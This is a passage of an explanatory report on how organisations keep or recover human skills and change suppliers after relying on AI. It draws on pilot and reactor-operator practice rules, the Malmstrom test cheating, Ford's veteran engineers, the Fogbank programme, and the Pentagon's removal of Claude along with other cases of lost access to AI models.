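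*FAA Has Opportunities To Better Inform International Pilot Training for Boeing Aircraft* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2022) reports a survey in which 22 of 29 countries said they required airlines to have a policy on managing automation, which the FAA does not require. Such a policy is a declared measure, though, and the airline with the "low-threat" rule had one. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European regulator EASA is more cautious than the FAA about extensive manual flying on commercial flights and asks for a careful assessment of when to allow it. EASA also recommends that airlines use recorded flight data to check whether manual flying leads to more or larger deviations from normal precision. The same data could presumably provide the missing count of hours.

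The FAA plans to begin a review of competency-based training in 2026, according to FlightGlobal's *FAA to study 'competency-based' pilot training methods*. In this method, instructors grade pilots on nine general abilities, including manual control of the flight path. Supporters say it prepares pilots for failures that no exercise has covered. The United States has objected that instructors grade inconsistently, even within one airline, and that nobody has compared the method with conventional training in a trial. If the grades are inconsistent, an airline can't tell whether a change in its average grade comes from its pilots or its instructors.

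Thirteen years after the first alert, the FAA has binding rules on training in manual flying and a good deal of advice about manual flying itself. None of these documents sets a minimum number of manual flying hours or requires airlines to report how many their pilots fly.

### Shifts at a reactor and landings in an aircraft

An American airline pilot may fly a type of aircraft only after making at least three take-offs and landings in it in the preceding 90 days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires much more practice from reactor operators. According to Gan and Gan, an operator must do the job on at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter to keep an active licence. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11 per cent of a full-time quarter of 520 hours.

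A reactor operator who falls short of the practice requirement must complete 40 hours of shift work under supervision before resuming the job alone. Those hours must include a tour of the plant and the procedures for handing over a shift. The rule is useful because it gives operators a way to regain their proficiency after a lapse. An organisation that used AI could require a similar period of supervised work from employees who had not done a task themselves for a year.

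The pilots' count captures recent experience of takeoff and landing, the two parts of a flight that pilots still usually fly by hand. It measures demonstrated performance, and it is easy to record and hard to misreport because every landing leaves a record. But three landings provide only minutes of practice. A pilot can stay fully current by making three flights with the autopilot on from 500 feet after takeoff until shortly before the runway. The rule also does not require pilots to navigate without the map display or notice a failed instrument, the skills that gave Casner's pilots the most trouble.

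A reactor shift covers far more of the job, since the operator has to know the plant's current state, work with the crew and follow recent changes in equipment and procedures. However, an operator who merely sits through a quiet shift gets the same credit as one who thinks ahead. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills longer if they stay mentally engaged while the automation flies. Reactors also mostly run steadily, so an operator could work every required shift for years without meeting a serious fault.

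The reactor rules make up for this with tests. Every operator must pass an operating test each year and a written examination at longer intervals. Operators must also practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary.

How a rule counts time also affects how long someone can go without practice. The pilots' rule counts 90 days back from the current date, but the reactor rule uses calendar quarters. An operator who works seven shifts in the first week of January and seven in the last week of June meets the requirement in both quarters, despite a gap of more than five months. An organisation that sets a practice requirement can avoid such long gaps by counting back from the current date.

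Neither regulator appears to have based its number on a measured rate of skill loss. Gan and Gan would instead have regulators work backwards from how well people need to perform unaided until help arrives.

### Perfect scores at Malmstrom

Tests can fail for a different reason, as the US Air Force discovered at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The base operates about a third of the country's land-based nuclear missiles. Its launch officers work in pairs in underground control centres. They have never been ordered to carry out a nuclear strike, so the Air Force relied heavily on tests to judge their competence. Every month the officers took three written tests, on subjects such as launch procedures and code handling, and needed 90 per cent to pass.

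In January 2014 the Air Force announced that officers at the base had been sharing test answers. Investigators had found test material on a phone while looking into illegal drugs. Some officers had texted answers to others, and some had known about it without reporting it. The Air Force first put the number at 34 officers. Within two weeks it had risen to 92, nearly half the launch officers at the base, and about 100 eventually came under investigation.

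The Air Force's own investigation, published in March, found that the officers had been under great pressure to get perfect scores. Deborah Lee James, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that they had cheated to get 100 per cent, not because they needed help to pass. Commanders had been using the scores to decide whom to promote, so an honest 93 per cent could damage a career. When the Air Force retested its launch officers that January, the great majority passed.

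Even a competent officer will often fall short of such a standard. Suppose a test has 30 questions and an officer has a 97 per cent chance of getting each one right. The officer will reach the pass mark of 27 about 99 per cent of the time, but will get a perfect score only about 40 per cent of the time ($0.97^{30}$). The chance of three perfect scores in one month is about 6 per cent. If several colleagues report perfect scores month after month, the scores do not show whether they know the material almost flawlessly or have seen the answers.

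The Air Force removed nine commanders at the base, and the colonel in charge of the missile wing resigned. It also graded the monthly tests pass or fail instead of by percentage, so scoring above the passing mark no longer brought a reward.

Pass-or-fail grading hides gradual decline. In the example above, if the officer's chance of getting each question right fell from 97 to 93 per cent, the number of mistakes would more than double, but the officer would still pass about 85 per cent of the time. An organisation could tell each person only whether they had passed and record the whole group's average score without names, which would let it track skill without giving it a basis for deciding promotions. The commander would still have to resist judging the unit by that average, since a unit's reputation can create the same pressure as an individual's career.

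Malmstrom's tests were nominally a demonstrated measure, but after the answers began to circulate, a high score showed only that an officer had the answers. The pilots who switched on the autopilot during graded checks were responding to a similar incentive, though openly and within the rules. Both groups may have been quite capable of doing the work, but their superiors could no longer tell from these tests and checks.

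### Counting practice or testing skill

A practice count adds almost no work when people already do the task, as most pilots do with landings. It adds a lot when AI has taken over the work and part of it has to be given back to people. Suppose the ten remaining claims handlers at the insurer each had to work without AI for 56 hours a quarter, as a reactor operator must, and that they settled claims half as fast as they did with it. Each would lose the equivalent of 28 hours of output a quarter, or 112 a year. One day of testing a year would take eight hours of each handler's time, plus the time of whoever prepares and marks the test.

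The comparison makes the test look better than it is, however, because the hours of practice settle real claims and probably help the handlers keep their skill, while a single day of testing mostly measures it. The test also needs new cases every time, or the answers will spread among the handlers. Writing those cases is likely to be the largest expense, and an insurer that reuses last year's cases to save money makes the scores much easier to fake.

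| Measure | What it can miss | How the result can rise without more skill |
|---|---|---|
| Landings in the last 90 days | Navigation, failed instruments | Pilots choose easy conditions |
| Shifts per quarter | Rare faults, lack of attention | Operators sit through quiet shifts |
| Written test | Acting under pressure | People share the answers |
| Familiar simulator exercise | Unexpected events | Pilots rehearse it, or use the autopilot where allowed |
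| Unexpected simulator exercise | Problems that take weeks to appear | Earlier candidates describe it to later ones |
| Recorded flight data | Situations that never arose | Pilots fly by hand only in good weather |

A test is better than a count of recent practice for deciding whether someone can do the work today, provided the test resembles the situation in which they would have to do it. Haslbeck and Hoermann's result supports using recent practice as a rough predictor, but two pilots with the same number of hours can differ greatly in skill. A count is more useful as an early warning. If the claims handlers' unaided hours fall from 56 a quarter to 10, the insurer has a reason to test them sooner, even though last year's scores were good.

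Neither compliance with a practice rule nor a test result is easy to fake when the evidence doesn't come from the person being assessed. An aircraft's recorder shows when the autopilot was off, and a company could keep similar records of when its staff had access to AI. Such records can't prove that anyone was paying attention. The main safeguard for a test is that candidates don't know the questions in advance. This becomes harder to ensure as the test is repeated and as more depends on the result.

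The reactor rules combine practice and testing more thoroughly than the pilots' 90-day rule does, and they seem the better model for an organisation that wants to be able to take work back from AI. Regular shifts keep operators familiar with the plant, the annual test covers faults that may never occur on those shifts, and the supervised return is for operators who have fallen behind.

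## Documents and tacit knowledge at Ford and in the Fogbank programme

Pilots and reactor operators can keep up their skills because they stay in the job. When experienced people leave, an organisation keeps only what they wrote down or taught to someone else. The American carmaker Ford says it learned this while automating more of its quality control.

### Ford's 350 specialists

On 24 June 2026 Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, told reporters that the company had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who is in charge of vehicle hardware engineering, told them that Ford had mistakenly thought that feeding its design requirements to an AI would produce a high-quality product. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, Ford has hired 350 veteran engineers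 over the past three years, including many former employees and others from its suppliers.

The design requirements evidently left out much of what the veteran engineers know. Jacobs reports in *Ford learned the hard way that AI can't replace experienced engineers* that experienced engineers had left Ford and that much of their often undocumented knowledge never reached the AI's training data. The veterans now run compulsory weekly design reviews, where they look for likely failures before a part reaches the factory. They also train junior engineers and reprogram the AI tools.

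Much of the press reported this as a reversal. *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026) describes Ford as hiring engineers after laying them off for AI. Ford's statement, printed in full in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* (Rosenholtz), doesn't mention layoffs or rehiring. It says that Ford added more than 350 specialists "through internal promotions or new talent" to work alongside newer staff, and that AI is only as good as the people using it. But a Ford spokesperson told Fortune that the company had "hired" them, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). Whether they were hired or promoted matters because an internal promotion doesn't increase the number of experienced people at the company.

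The executives' remarks support part of the press account. They said Ford had trusted automation too much and had brought specialists back. But nobody has shown that Ford dismissed these engineers to make room for AI. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers after its AI got vehicle quality* (2026) describes Poon as vague about why they left, and notes that Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020.

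Ford has not gone back to working without AI either. Rogelberg describes a camera system that checks hose and electrical connections in 33 plants, and Ford has added more than 100,000 automated software tests. Rosenholtz suspects that the veterans are there temporarily, to train their replacements. The case is therefore better evidence of how an organisation can lose knowledge than of how long it takes to stop using AI.

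### What outsiders cannot tell about Ford

Ford has not published how many of the 350 engineers are former employees, how many engineers originally left, or which of their tasks the automated systems took over, so nobody outside the company can work out what the mistake cost. Salaries are probably the smaller part. At an assumed $200,000 a year each, 350 engineers would cost $70 million a year, whereas Rogelberg puts Ford's yearly recall costs in mid-2024 at $4.8 billion. The salary bill would equal about 1.5% of those recall costs, but there is no public estimate of the share that better use of experienced engineers would have prevented.

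The improvement in quality is just as hard to attribute. In June 2026 Ford came first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of problems in the first three months of ownership, up from tenth a year earlier. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said falling warranty and recall costs were saving hundreds of millions of dollars. But in 2023, around the time the hiring began, Ford put engineering, manufacturing, supply chain and quality under a single manager. It later set up a 40-person team to check software. Jacobs lists difficult vehicle launches and pandemic shortages among the earlier causes of trouble, and these may simply have passed.

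The timing doesn't show whether hiring the veterans improved Ford's ranking. Ford was still tenth after about two years of hiring, perhaps because better designs take years to reach customers or because a different change caused the later improvement. Ford also remained the most recalled carmaker in the United States, with 51 recalls in 2026 by late June, according to The Next Web. Galhotra calls recalls a "lagging indicator", which is reasonable, since many concern cars designed before the changes. Ford could learn more by comparing vehicle programmes that the veterans joined early with similar ones they joined late.

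### Making Fogbank again

Ford could hire people who knew the work, but the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear warheads, had almost nobody left to ask when it needed to make a material called Fogbank. Although AI played no part, the agency faced the same task as an organisation that wants to take work back from AI after many years. It had to restart something it had stopped, using whatever records, equipment and people remained.

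Fogbank is a secret material in the W76, a warhead carried by submarines. The government made it in the 1980s and then closed the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began a programme to extend the life of the W76, which required more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff with production experience had retired or left. The government had also dismantled the plant, except for a small pilot plant that had made test quantities.

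The NNSA recognised the danger at the start and sensibly planned to build a new plant early enough for two years of trial production, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make. It did none of the three properly. The new plant opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped for lack of money in 2003 and resumed in 2004, but the agency did less of it than planned. The agency dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because the Navy preferred a material that had been through nuclear tests, and partly because the agency was confident it could repeat what it had done before. In a review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

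In March 2007 the agency found problems in the final batches of the new Fogbank. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

### An impurity that nobody had recorded

The Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the warhead's nuclear components, explained the cause in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009). One ingredient had to be purified before use. The old method left behind an impurity that slightly changed the material's structure, and a later step worked only because of that change. The new plant's better purification methods removed more of the impurity, so the final product was worse. Once the investigators understood this, they worked out how much of the impurity the process needed, added it as a separate step and monitored the amount.

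The original Fogbank team had not known that the later step depended on the impurity, and they had never documented, tested or controlled it. Better record-keeping in the 1980s or interviews with every retired employee would therefore have left the same gap, because nobody had this knowledge, even tacitly. Ford could hire engineers who had the knowledge it was missing, but people in the Fogbank programme could discover the role of the impurity only by trying to make the material again.

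The finding also helps explain a dispute about what the NNSA had lost. GAO wrote that the NNSA had lost the knowledge to make Fogbank. The NNSA denied this in an FAQ, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), but admitted that retirements had made the job harder. Both may be right, depending on what counts as knowing how to make Fogbank, because the NNSA could have had every step of the recipe and still have been unable to make a usable batch.

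### How much the lost knowledge cost

GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. Only $22 million went towards solving the production problems. Another $23 million paid for a renewed attempt to develop the substitute, and $24 million kept the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles the warheads, on standby for a year. (Some accounts give a total of $92 million, which counts the substitute twice.) The standby cost included maintaining the technicians' skills while they had no refurbished warheads to assemble. An estimate of the cost to revert could easily miss that losing a skill in one place can leave people idle elsewhere.

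The one-year delay is weaker evidence about lost knowledge than it appears, because, as GAO observes, it almost exactly matches the late opening of the new plant. The plant opened in about March 2006 and, according to the NNSA, has made Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. The agency had allowed about two years for relearning the process, so its estimate was roughly right, and it missed its deadline because it began a year late. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation similarly argues that bad planning mattered at least as much as the lack of a trained workforce.

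Both sides of the political argument over new warhead designs had reasons to emphasise one cause or the other. Supporters of new designs used the episode to argue that the country could not maintain its old warheads indefinitely. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* draws the opposite conclusion from the Los Alamos article, that the agency only had to give the problem some emphasis. On either reading, the main point for reversibility is that even a well-funded agency that had foreseen the problem needed about two years of trial production.

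### Counting manuals and naming people

Counting documents is the easiest way to measure how much knowledge remains. A very low count is a useful warning, as it would have been for Fogbank in 2000, but a high count is much less informative. Ford, for example, had design requirements to feed to its AI, but they were not enough.

A document's age is also an ambiguous sign of whether it is still usable. A ten-year-old manual may still be good if the work has not changed, and someone may have updated a manual last month without checking that it works. It would be better to record when a person last completed the job by following the manual.

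Another possible measure is the share of procedures for which the organisation can name a current employee who has carried them out without the AI. The organisation should also record when that employee last did so, since the skill may fade over the years, as it had for one of the Finnish accountants. It can also list former employees who might return, as some did at Ford, but such a list loses value quickly. It would have been nearly useless about ten years after production of Fogbank ended.

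This measure can still miss work that nobody has put on the list of procedures, such as allocating depreciation differences at the Finnish firm.

### What happens when an AI writes the manual

Until recently, a new manual was some evidence that its author understood the work. The Finnish accountants wrote theirs after relearning their jobs, and could hardly have written it without doing so. An AI system can now produce a manual in minutes from old files, code or records of past cases, and nobody on the staff has to understand or even read it.

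Suppose a claims office has 40 procedures but manuals for only 16 of them, and those manuals are six years old on average. The manager asks an AI to write the missing 24.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures with a manual | 16 (40%) | 40 (100%) |
| Average age of the manuals | 6 years | 2.4 years |
| Procedures that a current employee has done by hand in the last two years | 14 (35%) | 14 (35%) |
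| Procedures that at least two such people have done | 5 (12.5%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Procedures that a newcomer can complete from the manual | 10 (25%) | 16 (40%) |

Both document measures improve greatly, but no employee can do anything new. The documentation rating in *When Not to Automate* would probably rise too. The exercise was still useful, since the last row assumes that six of the 24 new manuals are good enough to work from. It raised the document count by 60 percentage points and the office's ability to train a newcomer by 15.

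*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) calls the general pattern "capability masking". Managers see plausible output from an AI and conclude that the organisation still has the underlying ability. They then hire fewer people, including the juniors who would have learned the work, and the ability disappears while the output continues. The paper synthesises other research and presents no new data, so it explains how this could happen but not how often it does.

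The quality of an AI-written manual depends on the AI's sources. If the manager gives it recordings of departing employees explaining difficult cases, it may preserve knowledge that the office would otherwise lose. If it has only the existing paperwork, it can rearrange and explain that material but cannot supply what nobody recorded. An AI with every surviving Fogbank document could have written clear, seemingly complete instructions that omitted the impurity.

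### The truck factor

A procedure that only one person can do is almost as risky as one that nobody can do, since that person may leave, as the Finnish firm's key user did. Programmers measure this concentration of knowledge with the truck factor, the smallest number of people who could leave (or be hit by a truck) before most of a program's files have nobody who knows them.

The usual way to estimate the truck factor starts with the version history, the log of who created and changed each file. A program uses this log to decide who knows each file, giving credit for creating it and for changing it later. It then removes people one at a time, starting with the person who knows the most files, until more than half of the files have nobody left who knows them. The truck factor is the number of people removed. Because the program always removes the person who knows the most files first, it can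 occasionally miss a smaller group whose departure would have the same effect.

Here is a project with ten files:

| Files | People who know them, according to the log |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Anna |
| 5 and 6 | Anna and Ben |
| 7 | Ben |
| 8 | Ben and Carla |
| 9 and 10 | Carla |

Anna knows six files, so she is removed first. Nobody then knows files 1 to 4, but that is not yet more than half of the files. Ben knows the most of the remaining files, so he is removed next. Now nobody knows files 1 to 7, which is more than half, so the truck factor is two.

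Now suppose that an AI agent wrote files 1 to 4, 7 and 9, and that Anna, Ben and Carla approved them after a quick look. The log still lists their names on these files, so the calculated truck factor is still two. But nobody knows six of the ten files, even before anyone leaves, so the true truck factor is zero. Crediting the AI as the author would not fully solve the problem, because an engineer who studies and repairs AI-written code can come to know it well. A log of changes cannot distinguish that engineer from one who only clicked "approve".

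The company could check by choosing a few files at random and asking the person named on each to find a planted fault without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the group that used AI fell furthest behind on questions about finding faults, so this seems a good test of whether someone understands code that an AI wrote. If Anna can find the fault in only one of five files, the company should not count her as knowing the other four.

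Even a correct truck factor measures only knowledge of individual files. Rohde points out that developers in METR's first trial complained that AI tools lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project, such as the need to keep new code compatible with older versions. That knowledge concerns how the files fit together and whom a change would affect. A team could still have someone who knows each file after losing the only person who knew why the program was designed as it was.

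### Giving a newcomer the manual

A reconstruction test measures directly whether documents are good enough. Somebody who has the general training for a job, but has never done it, must complete it from the documents alone. In the claims office, a handler from another department might get the manual for injury claims and ten old cases that the office settled correctly. The assessor records how many cases the handler gets right, how long the handler takes, and every point at which the handler has to guess or would have asked a colleague, because each of those points is a gap in the manual that somebody can fill.

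Ford unintentionally ran something like this test. Its AI, like a newcomer, had the design requirements but not the experience behind them, and the results were disappointing. The comparison is loose because a trained engineer would have noticed some gaps that the AI missed.

The Fogbank pilot plant was closer to a deliberate test. Even with the plant's reduced budget, the NNSA learned there that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the material, and it adjusted the process to meet the requirements. GAO thinks the agency missed chances to learn more before the new plant opened. More pilot work might have revealed the impurity's role, which counting surviving records or finding former employees could not have done.

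The test needs a reliable way to recognise a correct result. The Finnish accountants could compare their calculations with FAMSyst's old records of the same clients. An organisation that hands work to an AI should therefore keep a set of finished cases from before the change, including difficult ones, and check them while it still has people who can tell whether they are right. Fogbank was a physical material that had to work in a warhead, so every attempt to reproduce it was slow and expensive. In an office, a test might take two people a day.

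A newcomer with 20 years in a similar job may pass by filling gaps in the manual without noticing them, so a recent graduate could fail with the same manual. The test should use the sort of person the organisation could realistically recruit. It also needs a different person each time, because anyone who has taken it is no longer new to the work. A newcomer who settles ten old claims correctly in a day shows that the manual is usable, but not that a whole department could learn from it quickly enough to handle 1,000 claims a day.

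The best time for a reconstruction test is before the experienced people leave. If a newcomer fails while an expert is watching, the expert can often explain what is missing and add it to the manual. If a newcomer fails at the same point after the experts have left, the organisation will have to investigate from scratch, as the NNSA did.

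## Switching costs when access to an AI model is withdrawn

An organisation that loses an AI model may not need its old manuals or former staff, because another supplier's model can take over the work. In 2026 the American government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, Anthropic had to suspend its newest models for nearly three weeks, and OpenAI announced it would stop supplying a popular programming tool. Of these events, only the government's order led to a lasting change of supplier.

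### Claude at the Pentagon

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Department of Defense and some other agencies six months to phase it out, according to CBS News' *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A memo described in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* gave commanders 180 days from 6 March to remove the technology and allowed exemptions only where "no viable alternative exists".

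Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026) reports that three civilian departments, State, Treasury, and Health and Human Services, said they had stopped using Claude by the following Monday. Other civilian agencies had been using it to write analytical reports, summarise documents and help with code, according to FedScoop. Getting the work back to its old standard may have taken much longer than the three days it took to stop using Claude.

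The Pentagon had a harder job, because Claude was the only AI model in use on its classified networks. A source close to Palantir, which runs the military's Maven intelligence platform, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping the model itself is simple. But the company had built many of Maven's prompts and workflows with Anthropic's programming tool, and Air Force Times (2026) reported in March that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system for classified use could take 12 to 18 months.

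In the meantime, some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, which the Finnish accountants also fell back on in 2015. This is the only part of the case in which people took work back from AI altogether. The official who mentioned it did not say how much slower or less accurate the manual searches were.

By 1 May, nine weeks after the order, the Pentagon had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for its classified systems (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress). Removing Claude took much longer. On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that the move was about 90 per cent complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after the order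 and more than five weeks after its original deadline.

Even these dates are uncertain. Michael said that Maven had moved to other models "months ago". But in MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, several people say that the department was still using Claude a week before the October announcement, and that Claude was embedded in Maven. Perhaps most of Maven had moved but a few users had not. Michael did not say whether his 90 per cent referred to systems, users or requests. Whichever he meant, the remaining tenth could be the hardest to move.

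The 220 days are also a poor estimate of how long the technical work took. The United States went to war with Iran the day after the order and used Claude in its operations. Some staff also delayed deliberately because they expected the government and Anthropic to settle. They had some reason to wait, since a California judge called the designation "illegal and baseless" in August (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court upheld a second designation by two votes to one. The two courts applied different laws, so the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude even though the California ruling still stood (Mondaq, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*).

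There is little solid evidence on what got worse. One contractor told Air Force Times that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. An anonymous official told Vincent that work that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the difference on features missing from the department's unclassified platform, such as agents and access to email, so it isn't a comparison of models.

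Switching models can also cause errors that a speed test would not detect. Lauren Kahn, a researcher and former Pentagon official, points out in Scientific American that people who have learned to look for Claude's typical mistakes may miss the different mistakes its replacement makes. To measure this, an organisation would need to compare the errors its staff miss before and after the switch. The Pentagon has not published such a comparison or a total cost.

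### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic's customers had no time to prepare for the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June and barred all foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the order 18 days later, and access returned on 1 July, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026).

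Anthropic's other models kept working, so customers could go back to an older Claude model under the same contract. Fable 5 had come out only that month, so few customers can have built much around it. A company that recovered within an hour in June 2026 might need weeks if it lost a model it had used for two years.

Customers went 19 days without the stronger models, although Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, notes that some American organisations got Mythos 5 back earlier with separate government approval. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, warns that the safeguards and terms of access had changed by the time the models returned. A customer that had tested Fable 5 in early June therefore had a reason to test it again in July.

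### The Cursor cutoff that never happened

Cursor is a programming tool whose users can choose among models from several suppliers. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, bought it in August. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and said it would provide no new ones before then.

OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). The tool, now called Grok Build, offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. Cursor therefore never had to replace OpenAI's models, so the case provides no measurement of the time or cost of switching. Users probably lost early access to new models for up to three months.

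The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reports that, after OpenAI threatened to withdraw access, Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5 per cent of user traffic. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, within hours of OpenAI's notice, Anthropic said it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor. As a company, Cursor could probably have managed without OpenAI.

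The 5 per cent figure is less informative about the people who sent that traffic, because it doesn't show whether they would hardly notice the change or would lose something like a nightly automation. Some may have picked OpenAI's models because the other models handled their tasks badly. They could have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists features that this would not have restored, including autocomplete, cloud agents, and automations.

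### Adding up the work

The most direct way to measure a switching cost is to list the work involved and put a price on it. Here is an invented example of a company that moves 40 automated tasks to another supplier's model:

| What has to change | Work involved | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Rewrite the instructions for 40 tasks | 160 |
| Integrations | Change settings, data formats and links to other software | 120 |
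| Fine-tuned model | Repeat the extra training on the company's own examples | 80 |
| Stored memory | Export what the old system kept about users and past work, and convert it | 40 |
| Evaluation | Run both models on the same cases and judge the differences | 150 |
| Approval | Complete security and legal reviews | 50, plus a three-month wait |

The 600 hours cost €48,000 at €80 an hour. Approval takes only a twelfth of the hours but probably causes most of the delay, so hiring more programmers would do little to speed up the switch. The Pentagon may have had a similar problem with certification. A full account would also include the cost of running both models for a while and the poorer results until staff get used to the new one.

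There is little published evidence on how large these switching costs are. The best comes from the regular retirement of old models, which forces customers to make a smaller switch, between models from the same supplier. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) summarises a case in which OpenAI gave six months' notice. Most programs need only the new model's name, but some settings that worked with GPT-5 cause errors with its replacements. Fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day as the model they are based on.

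Switching models can also change the price. Suppose a company sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens (pieces of words) a month and gets 200 million back. At the prices TecAdmin lists, this costs $650. The same volume would cost $2,000 on OpenAI's recommended replacement, but only $200 on a smaller new model, GPT-6 Luna. The company can save money by switching to the smaller model if it is good enough for the work, but can find that out only with a set of test cases.

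A customer also has to keep its test cases somewhere safe. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), OpenAI planned to close its evaluation dashboard on 30 November, 11 days before it retired GPT-5. A customer that had kept its tests only there would have lost them just when it needed them to judge a replacement. Google planned to send requests for two older Gemini models to newer ones automatically from 1 December. This requires no migration work, so direct accounting would put the switching cost at zero, even if the answers got worse.

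### What customers pay to stay

Economists rarely see a company's internal accounts, so they often infer switching costs from prices. If the company in the example expects to use a model for two more years, its €48,000 switching cost comes to €2,000 a month, and it should switch only if a rival would save it more than that. If two models are equally good and an outsider sees the company stay with the one that charges €1,500 a month more, the outsider can infer that switching would cost the company at least €36,000.

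In a 2002 paper, *A Quick-and-Easy Method for Estimating Switching Costs*, the economist Oz Shy showed how to make a similar estimate from only prices and market shares. For two sellers, A and B, the cost to one of A's customers of moving to B is

$$S_A = p_A - \frac{N_B}{N_A + N_B}\,p_B,$$

where $p$ is a seller's price and $N$ its number of customers.

Suppose A charges €100 a month and has 60,000 customers, while B charges €90 and has 40,000. Then the cost of switching away from A is $S_A = 100 - 0.4 \times 90 = 64$. To win over A's customers, B would have to cut its price to €36, which is €64 below A's. It would then have all 100,000 customers and earn €3.6 million a month, the same as it earns now. Shy assumes that A has set the highest price at which B gains nothing from such a cut, and derives the switching cost from that price.

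The same calculation gives $S_B = 90 - 0.6 \times 100 = 30$ for B's customers. The two switching costs differ greatly even though the prices are only €10 apart, so the gap between two list prices is not a switching cost.

The formula depends on several strong assumptions: each customer buys from only one seller, all of a seller's customers face the same switching cost, the products are otherwise equally good, and serving a customer costs nothing. The last two are especially doubtful for AI. If each customer costs €50 a month to serve, the formula has to use the sellers' margins of €50 and €40, and A's figure falls from €64 to €34. If customers also think A's model is worth €20 a month more than B's, only €14 of the €34 is a switching cost.

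Many AI customers use several suppliers at once, as Cursor's users do. Shy's method is more useful to a regulator who wants a rough comparison between markets than to a hospital that wants to estimate its own switching costs.

### Why few customers leave

A third approach is to count how many customers change supplier each year. This figure is easy to track but hard to interpret, because satisfied customers may stay even when they are free to leave. Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer discuss this difficulty in *Coordination and Lock-In*, their 2007 survey of research on switching costs. People buy the same product again both when switching is costly and when they have a lasting preference for it.

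Before February 2026, many Pentagon staff thought Claude was the best model available, and the Pentagon's classified networks had no other. The switching rate on those networks was zero, but it would also have been zero if every user had disliked Claude, because they had no alternative.

Researchers can learn more by observing how customers respond to a new reason to leave. Suppose 3 per cent of a supplier's customers leave in a normal year. If 25 per cent leave after a 20 per cent price rise, most of them probably could have left earlier but were satisfied. If only 4 per cent leave, switching may be expensive, or the model may still be worth the higher price. A withdrawal gives better evidence of switching costs than a price rise because satisfied customers also have to move, and anyone who keeps records can measure their switching costs.

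### A new supplier is still a supplier

A firm that can change its AI supplier in a day may still be unable to work without AI. If the insurer with ten remaining claims handlers kept a second supplier ready, its switching cost would be close to zero, but returning the work to people would still take eight months.

A hospital could be in the opposite position. Its radiologists may read enough scans unaided that they could work without AI tomorrow, but its only approved AI product would take a year to replace. If each organisation averaged its two scores, the insurer and the hospital might get the same result, although they would need different plans.

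Easy switching between models may even make it harder to stay independent of AI. If a second model takes over within seconds whenever the main one fails, staff never have to work without AI, and managers never find out what their staff can no longer do. Two suppliers that back each other up could create the kind of dependence that Google exposes through planned outages of Chubby, its lock service.

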